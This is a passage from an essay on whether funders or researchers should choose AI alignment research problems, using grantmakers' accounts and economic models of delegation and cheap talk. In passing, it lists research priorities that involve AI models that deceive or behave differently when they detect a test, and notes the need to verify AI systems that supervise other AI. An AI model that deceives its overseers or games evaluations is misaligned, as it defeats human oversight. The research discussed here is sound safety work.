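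A director can't escape the problem, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that a method's score on today's models has a correlation of r with how well it would work on far more capable ones, and that both vary between methods along bell curves. Whoever picks the best-scoring of ten methods gets one that is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations better than the typical method on today's tests. On the measure that matters, its expected advantage is only

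1.54 × r

standard deviations. With r at 0.8 the advantage is 1.23, and with r at 0.2 it is 0.31. This holds whether a foundation or a researcher does the picking, because both are reading the same test results. A director could do better only with some other source of insight, such as a theoretical reason to expect that a method will carry over to more capable systems. Researchers would presumably find such a reason first.

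In Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob, funders contribute to the problem by paying for tangible results. In another of Wentworth's stories, the head of an AI company listens to two safety thinkers with incompatible views and adopts the view that seems to let the company keep racing. Both stories are fictional, but they suggest that weak feedback corrupts the judgment of funders and executives as well as researchers. In 2023, however, Wentworth credited real funders with understanding alignment well enough to identify useful work. Someone who had talked to funders replied that they mostly rely on superficial markers, and that handing out the money blindly might not be much worse.

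A funder can, however, offer patience, which is more valuable when feedback is weak. If Alice's problem is the one that matters, somebody may have to pay her for five years without seeing results. A critic of Wentworth's in the 2023 discussion argued for secure research posts, pointing out that France has unusually many of them for its size and had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the United States. This is suggestive at best, since mathematicians can check a proof and alignment researchers have no equivalent for most of their claims. A funder who can't tell Alice from somebody merely stuck will also pay for many wasted years. Still, long grants without conditions are one way to cope with weak feedback, and they don't require the funder to choose anyone's problem.

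### Few exchanges before a deadline

One of the harsher critics in the comments on Wentworth's 2024 post conceded that the alignment field as it then stood would eventually solve the real problems by working outwards from the easy ones, but objected that this would take a really long time. Wentworth's remark about interpretability needing ten times as long is similar. For both, much of the case against leaving the field to itself depends on how soon very capable AI arrives.

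Resolution's founders argued in 2026 that organisations pursuing different approaches exchange ideas too slowly. If they do so every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, the field gets "very few cycles", or six in three years. This matters because researchers in one specialty often need an answer from another. Theorists may prove that debate is safe once training has settled into a stable state, but the proof is of little use if practical training never reaches that state, and they need someone who studies how networks learn to tell them whether it will. Two groups that discuss this only twice a year could easily spend half the available time finding out that they had misunderstood each other, whereas in a shared office they might find out in a week.

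The six-month interval is a supposition, and published results spread much faster. But half-formed ideas and failed attempts often go unpublished, and urgency can lead researchers to share even less just when they most need to see each other's results. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI to take off within two years might feel they can't stand around writing.

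Resolution's founders are arguing for putting researchers together, though, which is different from having somebody choose their problems. People who share a building can adjust to one another faster and pick up more unwritten knowledge, but this is still mutual adjustment. It also has a drawback for everyone else, because the founders acknowledge that the field is short of experienced people to start new organisations and that their own hiring may add to the shortage.

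It is harder to say whether urgency favours a director. Hayek thought rapid change was a reason to leave decisions to the person on the spot, and that applies well to a research group when a new model has just upset its plans. If the group needs a foundation's permission to change direction, it may lose a month out of thirty-six.

The deadline, however, isn't local knowledge. If superintelligence is three years away, a theory that needs fifteen years of work is a poor choice however promising its next step looks, unless AI can speed up the work. A researcher absorbed in the next step might resist this conclusion, and a funder could usefully insist on it. But funders have no special knowledge of the date, and people who follow AI closely disagree about it. Carlini, for instance, didn't expect full human-level AI within two or three years of March 2025, but stressed that the error bars were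 large. If a director plans the whole field around one date, the plan depends on that date being about right. Researchers who expect different dates will cover several possibilities between them, although the division of effort would match the probabilities of those dates only by luck.

Hayek had already conceded that central steering has an advantage when a goal is known to be achievable, and a deadline strengthens that case. A deadline does much less to justify central steering when someone has to decide which of several untested ideas deserves another six months.

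### Working towards a goal that nobody has divided up

Alignment researchers have an outside goal from the start, which Polanyi allowed only in emergencies and only for willing scientists. Many people are willing, as applications to MATS rose about twentyfold over three years, according to Transformer. If Polanyi's exception covers anyone, it should cover people who volunteer in such numbers.

Volunteers don't spread evenly over the work, however. The publication Transformer describes research gathering around a few small clusters. The best-known is mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer models. In a 2024 paper, language-model researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe attributed its appeal partly to students' need for advisers and funders' need for grant recipients. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest misguided and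 attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers associated with the company.

If Hendrycks is right, funders helped cause the crowding, so we can learn little from it about what researchers would do if left alone. Resolution's founders similarly complain that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Managers at those companies could have spread researchers across more approaches, but evidently didn't.

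It is also doubtful that anyone could assign the problems well. Researchers often tell Wentworth that their work may become a useful part of a larger solution. Wentworth objects that it is very hard to design a useful part without knowing what the rest looks like. This is a fair objection to the researchers, but a director who assigned the parts would need to know even more about the whole.

A second, more favorable reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* questioned whether the field should aim at one given problem. The reviewer thought people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, if these are well developed. The reviewer also thought a field that sought deep scientific understanding might do better than one that tried to solve "the problem" directly. This would bring alignment close to Polanyi's idea of pure science, and donors who are paying for safety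 may find that hard to accept.

A shared goal can guide people without anyone giving them tasks, as Carlini's change of job illustrates. Carlini had potential funders for a new security nonprofit and briefly considered a university post, but chose Anthropic, mainly to influence large models before their release. He also chose it because he thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising other people on theirs. A funder who knew only the goal could not have matched him to that job. But Carlini was an established researcher with several good options and years of experience to judge them by, and it is much less clear that a student new to the field would choose as well.

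## The reply that funders see the whole field

A student choosing a first problem in alignment can't easily find out how many other people have just chosen the same one, but a funder with several hundred applications can count them. That count is part of field-level knowledge, which is knowledge of who works on what, what nobody works on, and which proposed ideas got no funding.

The reply to Hayek and Polanyi is that funders have this knowledge, researchers mostly don't, and it can be worth more than anything researchers know about their own corner. The reply works even if researchers are neither foolish nor slaves to fashion. Suppose ten groups each pick one of ten equally promising problems at random, without knowing what the others have picked. The expected number of problems that nobody picks is

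10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5

So nobody works on about a third of the problems while groups double up on others, even though no group made a bad choice. Someone who could see all ten choices could improve the allocation by moving a few groups, without understanding the research.

### What Coefficient Giving can see

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, claims two advantages of this kind for the organization. First, its staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, watched what came of them, and had "special funder access to private information about grantees". Second, they notice what is missing. Muehlhauser writes that many critical gaps remain for which Coefficient Giving hasn't received good applications, and that dozens of new projects need founders.

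An exchange below the post gives some idea of the private information. The writer Scott Alexander sometimes helps another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, choose its grants. He could name five organisations that seemed able to make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might look short of money. It might be trying not to depend on Coefficient Giving, for instance, or Coefficient Giving might have just approved a huge grant that outsiders hadn't heard about. Muehlhauser also knew things that counted against some of the other fund's grantees.

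Muehlhauser was recruiting grantmakers, so he had a reason to stress how much they know, but his claim about their private information is hard to doubt. That information is mostly about organisations. It can help a funder decide whether a group deserves another $10 million, but is much less useful for deciding whether the group should work on lie detectors or on theory.

The gaps are also mostly missing organisations. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps are a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and projects to build and promote better technology for monitoring models' written reasoning or for verifying agreements. Only the technology involves much research. Researchers who follow their own curiosity are unlikely to found an auditing firm, however well they adjust to one another's results. A funder who sees that the field needs one therefore has good reason to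 look for a founder.

A gap in research is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody has thought of the problem, or nobody with the right skills knows that money is available. Or perhaps thirty able people have thought of it, and each decided after a week that it couldn't be done. A funder receives no application in any of these cases, and can tell them apart only by asking the thirty people what they know.

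People outside the funder may also notice a gap first. Julian Hazell, who made grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, describes an example in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). The training programme MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, but in 2019 it was a side project of some students who thought there should be a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving gave $250,000, and the first cohort had five fellows. Hazell offers this as evidence of grantmakers' track record. It does suggest that they can recognise a good idea early, but Hazell chose a successful example, and the idea came from the students.

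### Who drew the Alignment Project's map

The UK's Alignment Project is a useful test case because its staff have described how they chose their priorities. AISI received about 800 applications to the fund, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Besides the 60 projects it funded, its staff and reviewers know of about 740 ideas that people wanted to pursue, which gives them a view of the field that no individual researcher has. The fund also reached people well outside the usual alignment groups. For example, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

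But the fund's staff had published their priorities before they read any of these applications. In the research agenda for The Alignment Project, they write that they deliberately focused on areas they think the AI safety community "currently underrates". They also warn that the amount of detail on each area is not a sign of its importance, because much of the difference comes from where their own teams and collaborators had worked. Many of the alignment questions, for instance, concern debate and other methods for overseeing AI systems that may be more capable than their overseers.

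So the detail on this funder's map, at least, came largely from local knowledge, and the choice of areas probably did too. To judge that the field underrates an area, somebody has to know how much work it gets, which is field-level knowledge, and how much it deserves, which depends on importance and tractability. A funder can count forty people working on debate, but the count doesn't show whether forty is too few. AISI employs alignment researchers who can form a view about that, but they are one group with one history, and they probably wouldn't have spent so long on debate if they hadn't thought it promising.

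The agenda openly acknowledged all this and tried to limit the damage. It invited proposals on problems it hadn't listed, pointed readers to other lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and said that AISI would try to fill in the thinner areas later. Uneven detail may still steer applicants, since it is much easier to write a proposal on an area where someone has already set out the subproblems. AISI could check by comparing the number of applications in each area with the amount of detail it had published on it.

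The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had planned to open another round in the summer. It later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. What its staff learned from the 740 unsuccessful applications will help others choose problems only if the staff share it.

### Five days a year for each researcher

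Grantmakers usually don't know their field in depth. Hazell advises anyone who wants to spend six months on a single research question to find a different job, because grantmakers cover a broad area and have to "defer a decent amount". Their coverage also has gaps. Even at an organisation that has made grants for a decade, Hazell writes, there are surprisingly many important areas that few people have looked into, and a week's shallow investigation of one can turn up exciting opportunities.

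Nobody knows exactly how many AI safety grantmakers there are. Hazell spent twenty minutes on an estimate and put the number working full-time worldwide at 30 to 60. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch assumed 50 grantmakers and about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety, or 28 per grantmaker. That looked like plenty of grantmakers to Abramovitch, since many of the 1,400 work at companies or in government and need no grants, and renewing a grant to an established group ought to be quick.

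A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing as "cb", replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio wasn't very informative. Cb argued that a lot of grantmaking brings new people into the field, so the better comparison is with everyone who could be working on AI safety if funded. Cb added that renewals can also take time, because grantmakers advise on plans and help with important hires. Abramovitch accepted that bringing people in takes longer but was otherwise unconvinced, and replied that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should do the projects themselves.

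The knowledge problem remains whichever of them is right. Hazell guesses that a third of the job at Coefficient Giving was work other than making grants. If that is typical, and a grantmaker works 230 days a year, the time available for each person in the field is

230 × ⅔ ÷ 28 ≈ 5.5 days a year

That is enough time to learn what somebody works on and roughly how it is going, but not to hear of a failing method or a promising hunch in the week it turns up. If half of the 1,400 need no grants, the figure doubles to eleven days, which makes little difference. Searching for founders takes up some of that time too.

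Funders' overview of the field also goes out of date because they are short of time. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving doesn't have time to check every few months whether each grantee could use more money. Hazell regularly saw it turn down or delay proposals that plausibly deserved funding, mostly because nobody was free to assess them properly. A refusal for that reason isn't evidence about the quality of the idea, so anyone who later treats the list of refusals as a list of bad ideas will be misled.

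Coefficient Giving has responded by cutting approval steps. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and more decisions happen "closer to the grantmakers with the most context". This applies Hayek's argument inside a foundation. Hazell explains that a grant that looks obviously good to someone who has spent months on one area may not look that way to a chief executive with many other responsibilities. So even within the largest funder, nobody really sees the whole field. Different staff see different parts of it, and they have the familiar difficulty of getting what they know to whoever decides.

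One result of the changes was a $10 million grant that Coefficient Giving approved 12 days after the first conversation. It went to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to help set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A funder can establish in 12 days that the field could use more first-rate mathematicians and that one of them is willing to recruit others, but that is far too little time to work out which theorems are worth trying to prove. Coefficient Giving presumably needed only field-level knowledge to make this grant, because Tsimerman and the recruits can choose the theorems themselves.

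### How biomedical scientists explored their field

Evidence that researchers who chose their own problems had explored a field badly would strengthen the case for steering. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence of this from biomedical chemistry. It treats knowledge as a network of molecules, with two molecules linked if they appear in the same document. The study covered more than 2 million papers, almost 300,000 patents and over 30,000 molecules, according to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*, and the papers run from 1976 to 2010, according to Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*.

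Rzhetsky and colleagues modeled how scientists choose what to study, using five parameters, such as how strongly scientists prefer molecules that already have many links. They then tested thousands of alternative strategies on a supercomputer (UChicago Medicine, *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, 2015). They measured a strategy's efficiency by the number of experiments it needed to uncover a given share of the links in today's network.

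Real scientists mostly studied well-known molecules and their near neighbours, and they did so more over time. More efficient strategies involved bigger risks and more distant pairs as the field matured. A companion paper by three of the same researchers, *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), found that the mix of strategies in published work barely changed between 1983 and 2008, although the opportunities had changed enormously. According to UChicago Medicine, scientists were six times as likely to repeat known links as to create new ones. The companion paper acknowledges that the published record probably exaggerates their caution, because risky studies fail more often and nobody publishes the failures.

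This looks like the failure that the reply predicts, in which each scientist makes a sensible choice and the field moves slowly. But funders and their review panels, who were supposed to see the whole field, helped to make scientists cautious. James Evans, one of the researchers behind both papers, partly blames project-by-project funding, which prevents a scientist from balancing a risky project against several safe ones. The statistician John Ioannidis adds in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) that very little truly innovative research survives a review panel of 30 established people.

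Public funders have also had difficulty acting on information available to them. Nautilus describes work by Lixia Yao and colleagues, who found that earlier allocations and research influenced the division of American biomedical resources far more than current health needs did, even though information about which diseases were making people ill was publicly available.

Rzhetsky and colleagues propose funding people instead of projects, evaluating groups instead of individuals, and publishing failed experiments. None of these involves a funder choosing the problem, and the first gives researchers more freedom than they had. Evans does think the change has to come from the big funders, since scientists who need papers to keep their jobs can't simply decide to take more risks. One can believe both that researchers explored badly and that the cure is to trust them more, by giving them longer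 grants and fewer conditions.

Funders also lack the hindsight of Rzhetsky and colleagues, who could score a strategy because they knew which links scientists had eventually found. A programme officer in 1985 didn't have a list of those links, and nobody has one for alignment. But a funder could follow a general rule, "look further afield as the subject matures", without knowing where the discoveries are, by reserving some money for proposals unlike the rest. That would be mild steering, towards variety instead of any particular problem.

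It is doubtful that the rule suits alignment. Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine that concentrating on a small part of the network works for new fields, where many experiments have a good chance of revealing something. Parts of alignment research are surely still new in this sense. Ball also points out that the measure is crude, because working out how a known drug acts can be very useful but adds no link. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, told Inside Science that an observational study can't establish whether scientists were cautious because of policy or because caution made scientific sense.

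### Publishing the map

Even if funders see more than researchers do, it doesn't follow that funders should decide, because they could share what they see and let researchers decide. Hayek's person on the spot needs some knowledge of the wider system, and a published map of the field could supply part of it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) comes close to a map of the whole field. More than 100 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society contributed to it. The writers combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of priorities, then revised the draft several times in response to comments, including some from a two-day meeting in May 2026. They hope it will inform research funding, but nobody has to follow it.

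It is more specific than the Royal Society's lists of neglected subjects seem to have been. Its priorities on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, for example, include tests that still work when a model can detect it is being tested, and ways to verify the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI. It also helps readers judge where another paper would add little. Casper and Mindermann report that the science on child safety is comparatively mature and that the main obstacle is getting people to adopt common standards and safeguards.

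However, these are mainly judgments about importance and urgency. The summary of priorities covers seven policy areas without ranking the items or giving the number of people working on each. A student who reads that experts want better tests for deceptive models may well choose that problem along with fifty others who read the same page. To help people spread out across problems, the summary would also need to include head counts.

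The process also favours ideas that many people already accept, since the writers set out to present points of broad consensus. An area that most of the contributors underrate is unlikely to remain after several rounds of their comments, and those were the areas the Alignment Project was looking for. One remedy is to have several lists that disagree. A researcher can learn more from AISI's list and the Singapore list together than from either alone, and one who thinks both are wrong can ignore them more easily than a condition in a grant.

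A published map can create a coordination problem. Suppose it shows one problem that nobody is working on and that ten groups could take up. If each group decides independently and has a one in ten chance of taking it up, the chance that exactly one does is only 39%, which is the highest that any shared probability gives. There is a 35% chance that no group takes it up and a 26% chance that two or more do. A director could avoid this by picking a group, but the groups could also avoid it by announcing their plans, and a funder could help by keeping a public register where they sign up. Somebody would have to update the register more often than once a year, which is how often the Singapore list is revised.

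### What funders can't publish

Some field-level knowledge can't go on a public map. Applicants describe unfinished ideas in confidence, and would stop if rivals could read them. Grantees tell a funder which of their projects are going badly partly because the funder won't repeat it. A grantmaker who has lost faith in the head of an organisation can hardly publish the reasons. Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, and asks readers to trust that they exist. Other knowledge is tacit. Hazell looks for grantmakers who can judge whether a particular team will carry out a plan that looks sound on paper, and nobody could put that judgment on a map even if everyone agreed to share it.

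Most of this secret or unwritten knowledge concerns people and organisations. It gives a funder an advantage in deciding whom to pay, which funders have to do anyway, but little advantage in deciding what those people should study. The knowledge most useful for choosing problems is easier to release. AISI could publish the number of applications it received on each topic and perhaps, with the applicants' consent, short descriptions of rejected ideas, so that people with similar ideas could find each other.

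Private reports of failure are the awkward exception, because they are confidential and bear directly on tractability. If three groups have each told Coefficient Giving that the same method doesn't work, its staff know something that a fourth group about to spend a year on it needs to know. They could warn people that several groups had given up on the method without naming any of them, though in a field this small people might guess. They could also pay grantees to write up failures, which is one of the remedies Rzhetsky and colleagues suggest. A funder who did neither and simply turned the fourth group down would be steering well in this case, but the group would learn only that it hadn't been funded, and might take the idea to another funder who hadn't heard about the failures. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, someone suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing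 Fund more about why it doesn't fund particular groups, which would at least spread such knowledge among funders.

Publishing may also fail because nobody responds. Coefficient Giving published its long list of research areas in 2025, and a year later Muehlhauser still reported critical gaps without good applications. This is partly why Coefficient Giving shifted to active grantmaking. Its call for founders now lists initiatives it would like to see, and it uses talent scouts and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. But the Alignment Project also began with a published list and some money, and it had trouble choosing among 800 applications. Part of the explanation may be that a new organisation needs a founder willing to give up several years, whereas an existing group can start a research project next month. When nobody takes up a research problem although able people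 have read the list and know that money is available, the funder should probably ask a few of them why before paying somebody else to try.

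## A model of when to direct and when to delegate

A researcher and a funder each know things relevant to a project that the other doesn't. Who should decide depends partly on whose ignorance would do more damage. A small model makes this comparison exact, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured its quantities for alignment research.

Suppose a group's next project can fall anywhere on a line, with pure theory far to the left and experiments on today's models far to the right. The best point on the line is θ + φ (theta plus phi). The researcher knows θ, which depends on the group's own circumstances. If a proof is stuck and a new experimental tool works, θ is larger and the best project lies further to the right. The funder knows φ, which depends on the rest of the field. If forty other groups already run similar experiments, φ is negative and the best project moves towards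 theory. Both quantities average zero, and they are independent.

Choosing project a costs

(a − θ − φ)²

so a miss twice as large costs four times as much. The researcher would like a project that lies b to the right of the best one, perhaps because experiments lead to papers sooner.

A funder who decides alone knows φ but not θ, guesses that θ is zero, and picks φ. That choice misses by θ, so the average loss is var(θ), the variance of θ. A researcher who decides alone picks θ + b and misses by b − φ. Since φ averages zero, the average of (b − φ)² is var(φ) + b². If the funder publishes φ beforehand, the researcher picks θ + φ + b, and the loss is only b².

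| Case | var(θ) | var(φ) | b | Funder decides | Researcher decides | Researcher decides after funder publishes φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge matters most | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Field-level knowledge matters as much | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Strong researcher bias | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

If the funder does not publish φ, the researcher should make the decision if var(φ) + b² is smaller than var(θ). Raising var(φ) from 1 to 4 reverses the answer, because the researcher then knows too little about what is happening elsewhere. But the funder would do better still to publish φ and let the researcher choose. Once φ is public, the funder's overview is no longer a reason for the funder to decide, however valuable it is.

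A map of the field needn't be complete to have this effect. When var(φ) is 4 and b is 1, publishing the map and delegating works better than deciding centrally as long as the map removes more than a quarter of the variance in φ. Publishing helps much less when the researcher's bias is strong. A researcher who prefers a project 3 away from the best one will still choose it after reading the map, so the funder should decide.

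### Whether the funder can publish φ

The case for delegating after publication depends mainly on whether the funder can publish φ. Some of a funder's knowledge is confidential or hard to put into words, though most of that concerns people and organisations more than problems. The funder may also have a reason to slant what it publishes. If b is 1, a funder would like the researcher to believe that φ is 1 lower than it is, since this would exactly cancel the researcher's bias. A researcher who suspects this will discount what the funder publishes.

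Harris and Raviv (2005) studied a closely related model in *Allocation of Decision-making Authority*. A chief executive and a division manager each know something about how large an investment should be, and the manager wants a larger one than the executive does. Neither tells the other everything. The executive delegates more often when the manager's information matters more, and less often when the executive's own does. Harris and Raviv also find that the executive gains from a more transparent environment, whereas the manager sometimes gains from a less transparent one. This gives an alignment funder a reason to publish information that other people can check, such as the number of applications on each topic, because it is much harder to distort than an unsupported opinion that the field neglects theory.

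The model also assumes that the researcher knows θ perfectly, but the evidence on how well researchers judge projects is not very encouraging. Any variance in θ that the researcher can't account for adds to the loss from delegating. When local knowledge matters most, delegating without a map is still better as long as the researcher can account for more than half of the variance in θ.

On the other hand, the model favours the funder by assuming the funder has no bias. A funder who leans towards work that is easy to explain to a board would add the square of that bias to the expected loss from deciding centrally. Squared error is also an odd way to score research, where one great success can make up for many failures. It heavily penalises a project far from the expected best, though a funder might want a few such projects because nobody can be sure where the best one lies.

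### Asking the researcher

The funder could also keep the decision and ask the researcher what θ is. If the funder knows that the researcher wants to be 0.1 too far to the right, it could subtract 0.1 from the answer. But a researcher who expects this will add 0.2, a funder who expects that will subtract 0.2, and before long the funder can learn nothing from the exact figure.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information a better-informed sender conveys to a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, meaning when neither can gain by behaving differently, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' interests, the more detail the reports can carry.

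Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, φ plays no part, and b is 0.1. The most informative reports that researchers have no incentive to falsify are "low", for θ below 0.3, and "high", for θ above it. A funder who hears "low" picks the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "high" picks 0.65. A researcher whose θ is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so researchers with a lower θ prefer to report "low" and those with a higher θ prefer "high". If the cutoff were 0.5 instead, a researcher at 0.45 would falsely report "high", because they would like 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25.

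Within a range of length L, the average squared miss is L²/12. Weighting each range by how often θ falls in it gives a loss of

(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

A funder who decides without any report loses 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating costs b², which is only 0.010.

The number of ranges depends on b. According to the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), the best reporting has N ranges when b is at least 1/(2N(N + 1)) and below 1/(2N(N − 1)). Three ranges would therefore need b to be below about 0.083, and from 0.25 upwards the researcher's reports tell the funder nothing. The loss from asking works out at

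1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

With two ranges, the second term equals b², the entire loss from delegating, and with more ranges it exceeds b². So in this example, delegating is better than asking whenever the reports contain any information.

| b | Delegate | Ask, then decide | Decide without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

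The funder does better by delegating than by deciding blind until b² reaches 1/12, when b is about 0.29. At that point, the researcher's preferred project is more than a quarter of the whole line away from the best one.

Wouter Dessein established the more general result in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). As Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof summarise it in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (2026), delegating beats asking if both sides know the bias and the conflict isn't too large relative to the manager's uncertainty. A small bias distorts the researcher's own decision only slightly, but it does far more harm when the researcher reports to somebody else, because the report loses detail. At a b of 0.1, the loss from asking is about three times the loss from delegating, and at 0.01 it is 33 times as large. The proportional advantage of delegating is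 therefore greatest when researcher and funder nearly agree.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That should worry a foundation that lets grantees choose their topics but insists on approving every change.

### When asking works better

The result weakens if the funder knows something it can't publish. Suppose φ varies again and b is between about 0.083 and 0.25, where a report can only place θ in one of two ranges. The expected loss from asking is still 1/48 + b², because the funder can add φ to whatever it learns from the report. The expected loss from delegating is now var(φ) + b². Asking is better once var(φ) exceeds 1/48, which is a quarter of the variance of θ. So the funder can do better by keeping the decision even if the unpublishable φ matters less than θ, provided the funder has time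 to ask.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof mention that asking may also do better when the sender is only partly informed, or when the manager doesn't know which way the sender is biased. Both conditions are plausible in alignment research, where one researcher may lean towards elegant theory and another towards quick experiments.

People also lie less than the theory predicts. In an experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, a manager had to choose among three projects, and only a worker knew which was best. The two wanted the same project in three of the four possible situations and opposite ones in the fourth. The manager could decide after hearing a message from the worker, or could let the worker choose, with or without ruling out some projects first. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it when they conflicted. Overall, messages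 were more informative than the simplest equilibrium predicts, and managers often kept the decision.

A funder and a researcher who both want safe AI probably agree about most choices, so most of what the researcher says may be reliable. The funder most needs a candid answer about whether the researcher's own line of work is still worth pursuing, but that answer is likely to be among the least reliable, because honesty could end the grant.

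A long relationship might help. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies Crawford and Sobel's example with repeated exchanges. In a single exchange, complete reporting is possible only if b is zero. If the sender and receiver keep dealing with each other and care enough about the future, they can share the gains from telling the truth, though the receiver gets more. Alignment is a small field in which the same groups return to the same few funders, so this result may apply fairly well.

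Many funding decisions are also simpler than choosing a point on a line, because the funder only says yes or no to a fixed proposal. *Accept or Reject* finds that in such decisions, when the person deciding has no information of their own, asking for a recommendation leads to the same result as delegating. The applicant recommends acceptance often enough to get their way. Delegation's advantage over asking is therefore easier to see after a grant begins, when a group has to decide how far to shift from one approach towards another.

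### Duplication, delay and urgency

The θ and φ model has one researcher making one choice, so no work can be duplicated. *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* (Bolton and Farrell, 1990) analyses what happens when two parties could do the same job. Two firms consider entering a market that has room for only one, and each knows only its own cost. In each period a firm can enter or wait. Both lose money if they enter together, and entry is delayed if they both wait. A central planner could choose a firm immediately, but wouldn't know which had the lower cost.

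If the planner leaves the firms alone, a low-cost firm is more likely to go first because it is keener to enter, but there is some duplication and delay. Bolton and Farrell conclude that the planner should choose when the job is urgent and private knowledge matters less, and should otherwise leave the firms alone.

Suppose two alignment groups could each build a new test for deceptive models. One has suitable tools and would need four months, the other would need ten, and the funder can't tell which is which. If the funder picks one at random, the test takes seven months on average. If the funder leaves them alone and the better-equipped group eventually goes ahead, the test takes less than seven months as long as the groups spend less than three months waiting for each other. A three-month delay is a serious risk if other researchers can't proceed without the test.

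Short timelines make alignment urgent, but its researchers have a great deal of private information. Bolton and Farrell's result doesn't settle what to do when both are true, though it does suggest treating different jobs differently. Running an established test on each new model is urgent, and several competent groups could do it about equally well, so a funder loses little by assigning it to one of them. Developing an untested theoretical idea may be just as urgent, but assigning it to the wrong group could waste the whole effort.

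Bolton and Farrell also found that these coordination problems disappear as the number of participants grows very large, if everyone knows how costs are distributed. This helps little in alignment, where a specialised problem may have only two or three suitable groups. It helps more that researchers can talk to each other. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, point out that Bolton and Farrell's model rules out communication, even a phone call that would quickly settle the matter.

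### Coordination between groups

Alonso and colleagues allowed the parties to talk. An organisation has two divisions, and each manager knows only the local conditions of their own. Each division does best if its decision fits those conditions and is also close to the other division's decision. For division 1, the loss is

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where d₁ and d₂ are the decisions, θ₁ describes local conditions, and δ measures how much coordination matters. Either the managers talk to each other and each decides for their own division, or both report to an unbiased headquarters, which decides for both. The managers care more about their own division, so they exaggerate.

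Headquarters does not always do better, even when coordination matters a great deal. When δ is large, headquarters forces a compromise, and managers who expect this exaggerate more to move the compromise in their favor. Managers who have to coordinate with each other exaggerate less as δ rises, because they listen to each other to avoid a costly mismatch.

Alonso and colleagues' formulas show how large these effects are when managers value their own division three times as much as the other. When δ is 1, each manager wants headquarters to believe that conditions in their division are about 29% more extreme than they are, and wants the other manager to believe they are 74% more extreme. When δ is 10, the figures are 47% and 53%, so headquarters has lost most of its advantage and hears only slightly more accurate reports than the managers hear from each other.

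If managers put less than 17/28 of the weight on their own division, valuing it up to about one and a half times as much as the other, decentralization works better no matter how important coordination is. It also works better when coordination is relatively unimportant, however biased the managers are. Centralization works better only when the managers are quite biased and coordination is quite important.

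Alonso and colleagues use General Motors as an example of coordination without central orders. In 1923 its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange information, while division managers kept control of their own divisions. Alignment funders could do something similar by paying for workshops or a shared office.

The model fits alignment best where groups need to make their work compatible. Suppose one group builds lie detectors and another builds systems to monitor AI agents. Both would gain from testing on the same models, but each would rather use the models that suit its own method. If each cares nearly as much about the other's success as about its own, they can probably agree on which models to use without a funder stepping in. Two groups competing for the same grant, or working for rival companies, may need someone to impose a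 common standard.

The model doesn't cover crowding, though. Its divisions lose when their decisions differ, whereas ten groups that all choose the same problem would gain by choosing different ones. Headquarters also has no knowledge of its own, so the model leaves out the overview that funders say they have.

### A simulated funder and an unexplored field

All these models also leave out what a field learns over decades. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge, simulated this in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2017). In his simulation, possible projects lie on a two-dimensional landscape, with similar projects close together and more significant ones higher up. Scientists start at random places, and each project takes two to seven years. A scientist who finishes one tries to move to the highest neighbouring point, but needs a new grant to continue and competes for it with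 newcomers, who also appear at random places.

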